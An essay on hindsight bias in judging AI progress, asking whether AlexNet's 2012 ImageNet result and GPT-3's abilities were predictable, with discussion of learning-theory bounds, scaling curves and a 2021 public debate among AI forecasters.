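A new language model's abilities are more like the results of an experiment than like a war. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied how people judge experimental results. Critics often told psychologists that their findings were obvious and their studies unnecessary. Slovic and Fischhoff suspected that the findings seemed obvious because the critics already knew them.

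Munnich and Ranney describe an experiment in which people read about six scientific studies. The hindsight group read each study's introduction, method and results, then rated how surprising the result was and how likely it was to occur again if someone repeated the study. The foresight group read only the introduction and method, and rated two possible results as if each had occurred. For five of the six studies, the foresight group found the actual result reliably more surprising than the hindsight group did. The foresight group also thought the result was less likely to occur again for five of the six studies, though not the same five.

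A later study with 608 participants successfully replicated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the effect was 0.40 standard deviations, smaller than in the successful replication of Fischhoff's own work.

Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias by making people consider how the research could have turned out differently. Hal Arkes and colleagues got a similar result with neuropsychologists in 1988. Knowing the "correct" diagnosis biased the neuropsychologists much less when they had to give a reason for each of three possible diagnoses, although the bias persisted for two of the three. Warning people about the bias is less useful. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study in which Fischhoff told participants about it and asked them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

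### What this means for testimony about AI

When a researcher says "GPT-3 didn't surprise me", that is weak evidence that they expected its abilities. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expected them, and that 24 of those 30 now say they were not surprised. Suppose also that half of the other 70 found a good explanation afterwards and now say the same. Then 59 researchers say they were not surprised, but only 24 of them expected the abilities. These numbers are invented, but the same problem will arise whenever many people find an explanation afterwards and few forecast correctly.

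"Everyone was astonished" is also weak evidence, because people who say it may mean that they couldn't explain the result, even if they had thought it quite likely. Memory may also make astonishment look more common than it was. In the experiments in *The Role of Surprise in Learning* (2019), people recalled outcomes more accurately when the outcomes were harder to explain. If memory for technical news works similarly, people looking back over ten years of AI will remember the baffling results best and forget many that fitted their expectations.

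Some testimony is better than this. Branwen admitted to being surprised by GPT-3 and named the belief that had been wrong. Branwen did so despite already having an explanation for GPT-3's success that should have made the result feel obvious. But GPT-3 being surprising also supports Branwen's argument that experts had badly misjudged AI.

It is unclear how well these experiments apply to AI researchers. Most of the participants were students who read a paragraph or two about people they had never heard of. Foster and Keane's students only imagined being surprised, and Foster and Keane acknowledge that the students probably didn't feel the shock of a real surprise. An AI researcher may have watched progress for ten years and built a career on a view about scaling. Old papers and emails could help keep that researcher's memory accurate, but a reputation to protect could distort it more than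 anything in Fischhoff's experiments. Expertise does not reliably prevent hindsight bias, since neuropsychologists and experienced physicians have shown it about diagnoses.

### Collecting predictions before the results

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they expect before they can know the answer. Munnich and colleagues tried this in 2014. They told people that there had been 145 traffic deaths per million US residents in 2005 and asked them to estimate the 2010 rate. The median estimate was 190, and 79 percent of people thought the rate had risen. It had actually fallen to 106. People who had made an estimate and given reasons for it were typically "very surprised" to learn this. Those who saw the true figure at the start were typically only "slightly surprised", although there is no reason to think they had known any better.

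In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed collecting such predictions systematically in social science, before researchers publish their results. Readers could then compare a finding with what people had expected, and anyone who called it obvious would have to explain why the forecasters had missed it. Another method is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price gives a rough probability of that event. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues ran such markets alongside their attempts to repeat social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015.

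Forecasts of this kind record the person, date, quantity and probability before anyone's memory of them can change. But they don't measure explanatory surprise, and they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. In early 2020, researchers could have asked people what score GPT-3 would get on an existing benchmark. Someone would have had to think of the possibility that it could make websites in JavaScript before asking whether people expected it.

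## Was the success of deep learning unexpected?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the parameters that control those calculations. Language models are neural networks, so someone who thought in 2010 that neural networks were a dead end could hardly have expected GPT-3. Many researchers changed their minds after a contest in 2012.

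### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest using part of it. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, and the program then had to label new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. It could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

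The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists the results. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent for a version trained on extra photographs. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 percent.

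Measured by the winning error rate, AlexNet was a discontinuity. The rate had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and at that pace nobody would have reached AlexNet's result until about 2015. Two contests are a weak basis for a trend, but the other 2012 entries don't suggest that the field was speeding up. All five other teams did worse than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the winning error rate would have risen slightly.

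It is harder to find out what computer-vision researchers had expected. Nobody appears to have collected forecasts before the contest, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from what people chose to work on. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that no team entered a deep-learning program in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. A year later, the vast majority of entries used deep networks. The paper also quotes Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" this kind of network. The success of their approach gave them a reason to emphasize its earlier neglect, but the entry lists support their account.

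Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* includes a similar recollection of a Princeton course in 2008. Its author came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater where progress had stalled after some impressive results around 1990.

A team might have given neural networks a 20 percent chance of success and still stayed with the tools it knew, so choosing another method doesn't prove that it expected them to fail. Better evidence of doubt comes from a computer-vision researcher who introduced the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM and admitted having been "one of those skeptics". This researcher had told Hinton that he would need results on the field's own real-world datasets to convince it. At least one sceptic had therefore said beforehand what would change their mind, and AlexNet later provided it.

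Some pessimism from that time was about understanding scenes rather than labelling them. On 22 October 2012, Karpathy wrote in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012) that the field was "really, really far away". His example was a photograph of Barack Obama pressing a toe on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer needs to know about mirrors, scales and how people feel about their weight. Labelling a photograph correctly requires much less, so a person could have foreseen AlexNet's error rate and still agreed with Karpathy's post.

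### Why learning theory seemed to rule it out

Many theorists had a more principled reason for doubt. A program can get every training example right by memorising the answers and still fail on new examples, which is called overfitting. Statistical learning theorists try to guarantee that this won't happen, usually by measuring the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how much those models can memorise.

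*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains one such measure, Rademacher complexity. Take n photographs and give each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then search the whole class for the model whose answers agree best with the coin tosses, and average the agreement over many rounds of tossing:

R = average over coin tosses of [ max over h of (1/n) × Σ σ(i) × h(x(i)) ]

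Here x(i) is a photograph, σ(i) is its coin-toss label, and h(x(i)) is model h's answer. If the class contains only one model, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average and R is 0. If the class contains a matching model for every possible set of labels, R is 1.

*Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) gives the resulting guarantee in a simple form. With high probability,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + 2R

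If a model gets 2 percent of its training examples wrong and R is 0.05, it will get at most 12 percent of new examples wrong. If R is 1, the limit is 202 percent, which tells us nothing because a model can't get more than 100 percent wrong.

R tends towards 1 when parameters outnumber examples. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and can pass through any two points. A curve with a hundred adjustable numbers can pass through any hundred points, even randomly placed ones. Similarly, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer neural network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples, where d is how many numbers describe each example. For 50,000 small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million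 photographs, or 50 parameters per photograph.

The theorem guarantees that a model from a low-capacity class will do about as well on new examples as it did in training. It does not imply that a model from a high-capacity class will do badly. An upper limit of 202 percent on the error rate allows for an actual rate of 90 percent or 2 percent, so AlexNet's success did not contradict any theorem.

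People who expected large networks to fail also had a reason besides this slip. They could assume that the limits are roughly tight, so that real errors come close to them. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay from 2026, points out that under this assumption even a network with 100,000 parameters should be useless on new data. The assumption is sensible for the least favourable data a theorist can invent, but photographs of dogs are much more orderly.

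Scientists also had reason to doubt large models because they had seen many over-flexible models fit old data and fail on new data. A commentary from the University of Oxford retells Freeman Dyson's story of showing Enrico Fermi some calculations that matched Fermi's data. When Fermi heard that they used four adjustable numbers, he quoted John von Neumann's remark that with four he could fit an elephant, and with five he could make it wiggle its trunk. The past failures were evidence for giving large neural networks a low probability of success, though they came mostly from other kinds of model.

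Some theorists already knew that counting parameters might be misleading. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of the problem back to a 1996 paper by Peter Bartlett. As Zhang and colleagues note, Bartlett later proved a guarantee that depends on the size of a network's parameters, not their number. It doesn't apply to the kind of network they tested, so no one could have used it to predict that such networks would work. But a theorist who knew of it had less reason to think that having many parameters made success impossible.

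### The same networks can learn nonsense

By 2016 deep learning clearly worked, and theorists were looking for a sense in which large networks were simple despite their size. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes "cautious optimism" about this search early that year. Then Zhang and colleagues did an experiment that was easy to run and to understand.

They used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and trained several networks on it in the normal way. Then they replaced every label with a random one, so that a photograph of a frog might have the label "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. There was now nothing to learn except the list of answers. The table shows results with regularisation switched off. (Regularisation is any technique that discourages a model from becoming too complicated.)

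| Network | Parameters | True labels: accuracy on new photographs | Random labels: accuracy on training photographs | Random labels: accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
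| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but necessarily performed at chance on new photographs. On ImageNet, another network memorised 95 percent of more than a million random labels. The networks also fitted the data when random pixels replaced the photographs.

This is a serious problem for any guarantee calculated without using the labels. Inception's design, training method and photographs were the same in both cases, so such a guarantee would set the same limit on the gap between its error rates in training and on new photographs. With random labels, Inception made no errors in training but got about 90 percent of new photographs wrong. A limit that holds in both cases must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points, which makes it useless for the network that learned from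 true labels and got only 14 percent of new photographs wrong.

Regularisation could not be the whole explanation either. Without it, Inception still classified 85.75 percent of new photographs correctly, so the network was learning something general even though it could have memorised all its training data. Adding two forms of regularisation raised its accuracy to 89.05 percent, a real but small improvement.

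The experiment didn't refute the theorems, and it didn't show that networks memorise when the labels are correct. Training on random labels took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as long, which suggests that the networks learned differently in the two cases. The experiment also didn't rule out guarantees that take the labels or the trained network into account.

Theorists still found it striking. Hartford, in a presentation on the paper, reports that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, scored it 10, 9 and 10, and that it won a best-paper award. Zhang and colleagues wrote "to our surprise" about how little the random labels disturbed training. But this was four years after AlexNet. People were surprised in 2016 that their explanation for a known success had failed. This explanatory surprise tells us little about what anyone had predicted in 2011.

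One commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* objected that it treated theory as a single thing that either works or doesn't. The commenter argued that physicists before the Second World War had only partial tools for understanding the Sun, and would have been wrong to give up on them. The author replied that physicists by then knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from, and offered Lord Kelvin as a closer comparison. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the Sun was about 20 million years old, while fossils and the pace of evolution pointed to at least hundreds of millions. He did not know about nuclear energy, and more work with the physics he had would not have corrected his answer. The comparison seems fair, because the people who used capacity to judge neural networks also had sound mathematics but left out something important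 about the case they were judging.

### People who didn't see it coming

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a 2009 podcast that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he admitted that he had been wrong and asked whether he could have known better. He had taken several AI courses between 1998 and 2003, and he writes that hardly anyone, including most experts, predicted how neural networks would progress from about 2012. "Even with hindsight, I don't know of any principle" that should have led him to predict it, he writes. He adds that researchers still can't say which abilities will appear at which scale.

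He also recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about.

Aaronson asked his readers whether, in 2010, they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, answered, "Of course not." Belkin wrote that theorists had thought they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". Radically new methods might have taken a hundred years or a thousand. Belkin thought theorists had overestimated both how well they understood learning and how complicated human intelligence is.

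This testimony is better than most, because hindsight bias would push people to claim that they had seen it coming, and Aaronson's view from 2009 is on record. But neither of them is talking about the ImageNet error rate. Aaronson's old remark was about superhuman AI, and Belkin was answering a question about chatbots and image generators. Neither gives a probability. Belkin's "impossible" suggests a very low one. Aaronson had said only that he was extremely uncertain, and someone who is unsure whether a thing will take ten years or ten thousand should give a fair chance to ten. (Aaronson now thinks that in practice he let his ignorance stand in for a guess that little would change.)

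### People who did

A few people had predicted something like what happened. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. He assumed that nobody would lend AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had proved itself, so the field would have to wait until powerful machines were cheap. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, had similar expectations.

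Branwen's view is that progress was easy to predict, roughly down to the dates, for anyone who accepted this theory. The surprise was that such a fringe theory turned out to be right. Some arithmetic shows what this means for someone who hadn't accepted it. Suppose an outsider in 1998 gave the theory a 3 percent chance. Suppose they thought that the progress of the next 25 years was 90 percent likely if the theory was right and 2 percent likely if it was wrong. Overall, they gave that progress a probability of

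0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.046

or a little under 5 percent, for a surprisal of 4.4 bits. Once it had happened, they should have raised their belief in the theory from 3 to 58 percent. Moravec would have found the same progress unremarkable.

Whether outsiders should have expected deep learning to succeed depends mainly on whether 3 percent was a reasonable figure. Moravec's turning out to be right doesn't settle that. In any decade, many confident minorities have theories about the future of AI, and we remember Moravec because of how things went. If there had been thirty such theories, each incompatible with the others, and no way to tell which was more likely, an outsider could not have given each more than about 3 percent on average. It would then have been no great surprise that one of the thirty was right.

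Aaronson raises this problem about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also predicted rapid progress from computing power. Kurzweil made many other confident forecasts, including a "Singularity" around 2045, and they seemed to Aaronson too precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, commented that he was torn but had leaned towards Kurzweil over time. Some of the forecasts seemed to him to rest on little more than a belief that everything follows an exponential curve, but many had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than Norvig's own. It is sensible to give an outlier more weight as their predictions come true, but this takes decades, so it was of little help in 1998.

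People could instead have checked Moravec's reasoning. His argument depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, and it did. But nearly everyone expected that, including people who thought AI needed better ideas, so it was no reason to prefer Moravec's theory to theirs. A graph of neural networks improving steadily with more computing power would have distinguished the two theories. In a draft now circulating as *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Branwen can't recall seeing one and asks, "what graph should I have believed". Branwen also asks whether the people who ignored neural networks were wrong "or just unlucky".

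Branwen argues that researchers were in a trap. When computers are weak and data is scarce, a researcher does best by building human knowledge into the program. A general method such as a neural network does worst then, even if it would win with a thousand times more computing power. Its poor results put off funders and students, so nobody finds the techniques that would make it work until hardware is so cheap that people can try them with almost no funding. Progress that could have been gradual then happens all at once.

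The trap is hard to test because it is about experiments nobody ran, and Branwen wrote about it knowing the outcome. It does fit the ImageNet results, where neural networks went from no entries to a ten-point lead in a year. But if the story is right, it supports the sceptics more than the view that deep learning was predictable, because the evidence the sceptics would have needed could not have existed until shortly before 2012.

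The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell to 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.57 percent in 2015. The 2015 rate was below the roughly 5 percent that *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for a trained person. By then the trend was clear, at least for photographs, and anyone who still gave neural networks the same low odds of success as in 1998 was ignoring it.

### Was the theory there all along?

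Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks theorists should never have been so puzzled. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that guarantees already known for decades can account for how large networks behave. The simplest one ignores the size of the class and looks at the model that training actually produced. Before seeing any data, give each possible model h a share P(h) of your confidence, so that the shares add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

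error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

The class can be as large as you like, as long as the model that training produces had a reasonable share. Wilson gives larger shares to simpler models, meaning those that a computer can store in a smaller file. A model that needs K bits gets a share of about 2^(−K), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × K.

This guarantee distinguishes Zhang's two cases. With ten categories, a random label takes 3.3 bits to write down, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them can't fit in a file much smaller than 166,000 bits. At that size, the formula's added term is about 107 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Suppose instead that a network that had learned something general from the true labels compressed to 2,000 bits. Its added term would be about 12 percent. Real networks do compress well enough to give useful guarantees.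 Wilson cites a 2022 result that guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Wilson also shows that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A 150-term polynomial with increasingly heavy penalties on higher powers fits a simple curve to simple data, but can also fit pure noise. Gaussian processes, an older type of statistical model, reproduce Zhang's results with partly random labels. Wilson quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points.

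Not everyone accepts that the old theory survived. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, published days earlier. It credits a newer line of theory, on extremely wide networks, with a method that lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a larger one. But it still calls the results of Zhang and colleagues and of a 2019 paper "genuinely damning" for older approaches, including PAC-Bayes, the family of guarantees that Wilson defends. On Zhang's experiment alone, Wilson has the better case, since the file-size guarantee differs for true and random labels.

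If Wilson is right, Belkin and others were mistaken to think that theory made the success of deep learning impossible. Anyone who gave it a probability near zero for that reason should have known better, because the mathematics they needed was in print by 1999. But they could only have used that mathematics to conclude that success was possible. They would have needed some other reason to think it likely, because to use the formula, you have to train the network and then see how small a file it fits into. Nobody could have done this for AlexNet in 2011, and the useful guarantees for large networks that Wilson cites date from 2017 and later. Someone who gave neural networks a 5 percent chance because the networks had produced little for fifteen years was not making the theorists' mistake, and Wilson's explanation doesn't show that this person was wrong to be surprised.

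It also leaves some of deep learning's success unexplained. The formula guarantees that a network will do well if it fits its training data and compresses to a small file, but not that training will produce such a network. Larger networks tend to compress better than smaller ones, and Wilson calls the reason "a fascinating open question". Wilson also thinks neural networks are unusual in other ways, including how widely they can learn from examples in a prompt. He calls the breadth of this ability in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, "unprecedented".

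## Was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 unexpected?

Language models had been growing quickly for two years before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Brown and colleagues list models with 100 million parameters, 300 million, 1.5 billion (GPT-2), 8 billion, 11 billion, and finally 17 billion (Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released in February 2020). Each step brought better writing or better benchmark scores. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and a forecaster could have treated it as one more step, though a big one.

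Few-shot learning wasn't completely new either. OpenAI had already tried giving GPT-2 a task in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, with poor results. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real web searches. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, while the best systems scored more than 90 by 2020.

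### What the scaling curves implied

The best tool for predicting the loss of a bigger model was the set of scaling curves from Kaplan and colleagues. Their formula for model size is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word positions, and L is the loss per token in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion. So anyone could have calculated that perplexity would fall from about 10 to about 5.

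That figure assumes plenty of data and training that continues until the model stops improving. OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 after 300 billion tokens, so Kaplan's formula for computing power, (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 with C in petaflop/s-days, is a better guide. With GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, it gives a loss of 1.76. The constants behind both figures come from a different collection of text from GPT-3's, so neither figure is an exact forecast of the loss OpenAI would report. The curves did forecast that the loss would keep falling along the same kind of line.

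Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of computing power and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

It was less certain beforehand than it looks now that the trend would hold as far as GPT-3. The largest model behind Kaplan's curves had 1.5 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues had worked out that the curves must break down somewhere, because their formula for computing power eventually predicted losses too low for the amount of data such training used. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is well inside that margin. A careful reader might have given the trend an 80 percent chance of holding that far, in which case the surprisal when it did was 0.32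 bits.

The same OpenAI paper, published four months before GPT-3, warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", but it did not say which capabilities might change. It compared this with economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

### What GPT-3 did

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on the same mixture of text, which makes it possible to see what size alone contributed. The clearest jump was in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 problems of each kind, with up to 50 worked examples in the prompt. This is how the models did at adding two numbers below 100:

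| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% |

The change came at a larger model size for three-digit addition. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of these sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and GPT-3 got 80 percent. The increase is steep partly because OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The scoring may also contribute, because an answer with one wrong digit got no credit.

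GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's mistakes were also ones that schoolchildren make, such as not carrying a 1.

GPT-3's few-shot results on established benchmarks varied widely. The third column gives the best earlier result that Brown and colleagues knew of, usually from a model fine-tuned for the task.

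| Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze (choose the right ending for a story) | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions (questions from web searches) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
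| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

Random guessing on WiC would score 50 percent. GPT-3 could unscramble many words but could not spell one backwards. Its most convincing output was ordinary prose. Americans who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for articles from a deliberately bad model.

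Some of these scores would have been much easier to predict than others. TriviaQA scores rose smoothly across all eight model sizes, so someone could have extrapolated GPT-3's score from the smaller models' results. But someone who had seen two-digit addition results only for models up to 6.7 billion parameters would probably have predicted a score far below 100 percent for GPT-3.

### What people said before May 2020

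Few people wrote down a prediction. In March 2019 a forum commenter made several guesses about what would follow GPT-2, some right and some wrong. One was that the model would have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. GPT-3 fell inside that range, and even the lower end was more than sixty times the size of GPT-2. But the range was wide, and predicting a model's size is different from predicting what it can do.

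The most specific argument on the other side came out a month before GPT-3. As Brown et al. recount, Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had raised the record on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

At their figure of 1.5 points per doubling, going from 17 to 175 billion parameters (about 3.4 doublings) would raise the record from 68 to 73. GPT-3 scored 76 without examples in the prompt, which is not far from this forecast, and 86 with them. Most of the error came from the examples, which showed the model that the answer was always a single word. A forecast based only on size would have missed their effect. With examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model beat Turing-NLG, which was six times its size.

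OpenAI's decision to spend so much on GPT-3 suggests that its managers thought the model had a reasonable chance of success. But we can't tell from the decision whether they put that chance at 90 percent or 30 percent, because a large enough payoff can justify an investment even when the odds are fairly low.

### The first reactions

Branwen later recalled that most of the early reaction to GPT-3, in the spring of 2020, was unenthusiastic, and that OpenAI barely promoted the paper and didn't even tweet it.

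The best-known critic was a machine-learning practitioner who writes as Nostalgebraist and later wrote *Larger language models may disappoint you*. Nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in a post soon after the announcement, because researchers already knew that bigger models of this type did better and the few-shot scores were mostly lower than those of fine-tuned models. Nostalgebraist also argued that, in practical work, spending a few days preparing labelled examples would give better results than any prompt.

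A reader then asked what Nostalgebraist would have predicted from experience about a model with 175 billion parameters, and suggested that without a clear answer the review was only hindsight bias. Nostalgebraist answered that the model would predict text better, since each earlier increase in size had helped, and would do better on benchmarks, with or without fine-tuning. Nostalgebraist would also have expected fine-tuned models to still win on most tasks by a large margin.

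All three are correct, and the third is not trivial, since many people were excited about few-shot learning because they thought it could replace fine-tuning. But Nostalgebraist gave them after reading the results, and they are so vague that GPT-3 could have scored either 15 or 100 percent on two-digit addition without contradicting them. The reader replied that the paper seemed unsurprising to Nostalgebraist because there had been no definite expectation for it to contradict, and that nobody could have predicted the shapes of the benchmark curves.

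They also disagreed about what the graphs showed. The reader listed several benchmarks on which scores stayed flat through the smaller models and then shot up. Nostalgebraist looked again and saw mostly noise from small test sets. Noise may well explain some of the benchmarks, but it can't explain addition, where the models' scores went from 12% to 56% to 100% and a score based on 2,000 problems has a standard error of about one percentage point.

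Nostalgebraist had a better defence for being unmoved by GPT-3, having already been impressed by GPT-2. Long experience of generating text with GPT-2 had left no doubt that such models had learned a great deal about language. Nostalgebraist compared reading the GPT-3 paper to being a dog owner who reads a clumsy study proving that dogs can feel empathy, and then has to argue with people who think the owner doubts it.

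One commenter put numbers on the change in their own beliefs, which hardly anyone else did. Their confidence that language models could be scaled up had risen from about 60 to 90 percent. That is a Bayesian surprise of 0.33 bits (with the posterior first in the divergence), less than Dana had in the earlier example when her model solved 60 problems or more. The commenter wrote that the credences had not moved much but that the result had "changed my gut". They had believed in scaling intellectually but still expected, deep down, to find some catch. They recalled the 60 percent after the event, so it may be too high.

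### The argument of 2021

In November 2021, four people who had followed language models closely argued in public about whether the step to GPT-3 was unexpected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, had described a sort of person who "gets caught flatfooted" by systems such as GPT-3. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought this meant people like him. He objected that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly steadily along measurable trends, while Yudkowsky thinks that trends often break and that the important changes may come abruptly.

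Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, supported Christiano with a graph of the lowest perplexity achieved each year on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers had used as a test for decades. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, and the best earlier result for a model not trained on the collection was GPT-2's 35.8. Barnett considered this a discontinuity "but not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same result in one or two more years. He suggested that people were so impressed because OpenAI was good at marketing, but then withdrew the word "marketing".

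Branwen replied scathingly that GPT-3 mattered because of what it could do, which nobody could infer from a perplexity score. Branwen imagined asking a forecaster who has only Barnett's graph what score would let a model hack computers, whether few-shot learning would arrive at 100 million parameters or 100 billion, and how low perplexity must go before a company can make money. The forecaster can extend the line but can't answer any of these questions. Asked why perplexity is the right measure, the forecaster admits that researchers chose it out of thousands after seeing that it worked.

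This last point weakens Barnett's argument the most. Someone in 2018 could have plotted many measures, and some of those trends would have bent or stopped. By 2021, Barnett knew which one had stayed straight. Yudkowsky made the same complaint more generally, saying that somebody can always draw a straight line afterwards, once they know which graph to draw.

Barnett answered that he had claimed only that GPT-3 was predictable, not that it was dull. He argued that a competent observer who extrapolated charts in 2018 would have expected a model with roughly GPT-3's scores within a few years. Branwen asked who these observers were, and whether Barnett could point to anyone who had said in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear somewhat above GPT-2's size. Barnett could not, but he replied that this was a much more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level, and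 that people make very few specific predictions about anything.

Barnett also had evidence that perplexity is related to abilities. Google had people judge whether replies from versions of a chatbot were sensible and specific, qualities that ordinary users care about. The scores rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Barnett conceded that arithmetic was probably an exception, but he expected such exceptions to be rare. He found it suspicious that the abilities said to have jumped always seemed to be ones nobody could measure.

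The GPT-3 results support Barnett's view on TriviaQA and Branwen's on addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than a particular day. The loss averages over an enormous number of small predictions, so it can fall steadily while individual skills appear at irregular times. Branwen had similarly suggested that the smooth curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs and plateaus. If that is correct, it explains why both sides could point to real data. It also means that a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that a particular dangerous skill will appear gradually.

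Another participant defended trend lines by comparing them to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody in 1970 could have predicted the iPhone from a graph of transistor counts, but they could have predicted that computing had a long way to go and that large changes were coming. People who believed the graph were better prepared than people who didn't. This seems to be the best case for taking perplexity seriously. It is a more modest claim than Barnett's, since on this view almost every particular ability will still be unexpected.

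### Who deserves credit for not being surprised?

Christiano was willing to extrapolate measures other than perplexity, including benchmarks, revenue and the jobs that AI does. He wrote that people who work on language models usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about. If Yudkowsky and Branwen thought these were the wrong quantities, they could propose better ones, but he suspected that they couldn't predict anything measurable better than he could. He agreed with Branwen that people's surprise at GPT-3 had been real and not a result of marketing. In his view, pessimists had weak grounds for expecting the trends to break, and GPT-3 showed that the trends would continue.

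Yudkowsky replied that people deserved credit for not being surprised by GPT-3 only if they had predicted it in advance, preferably where others could see. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who he said had clearly predicted GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Amodei himself later said that OpenAI had not anticipated some of GPT-3's abilities.

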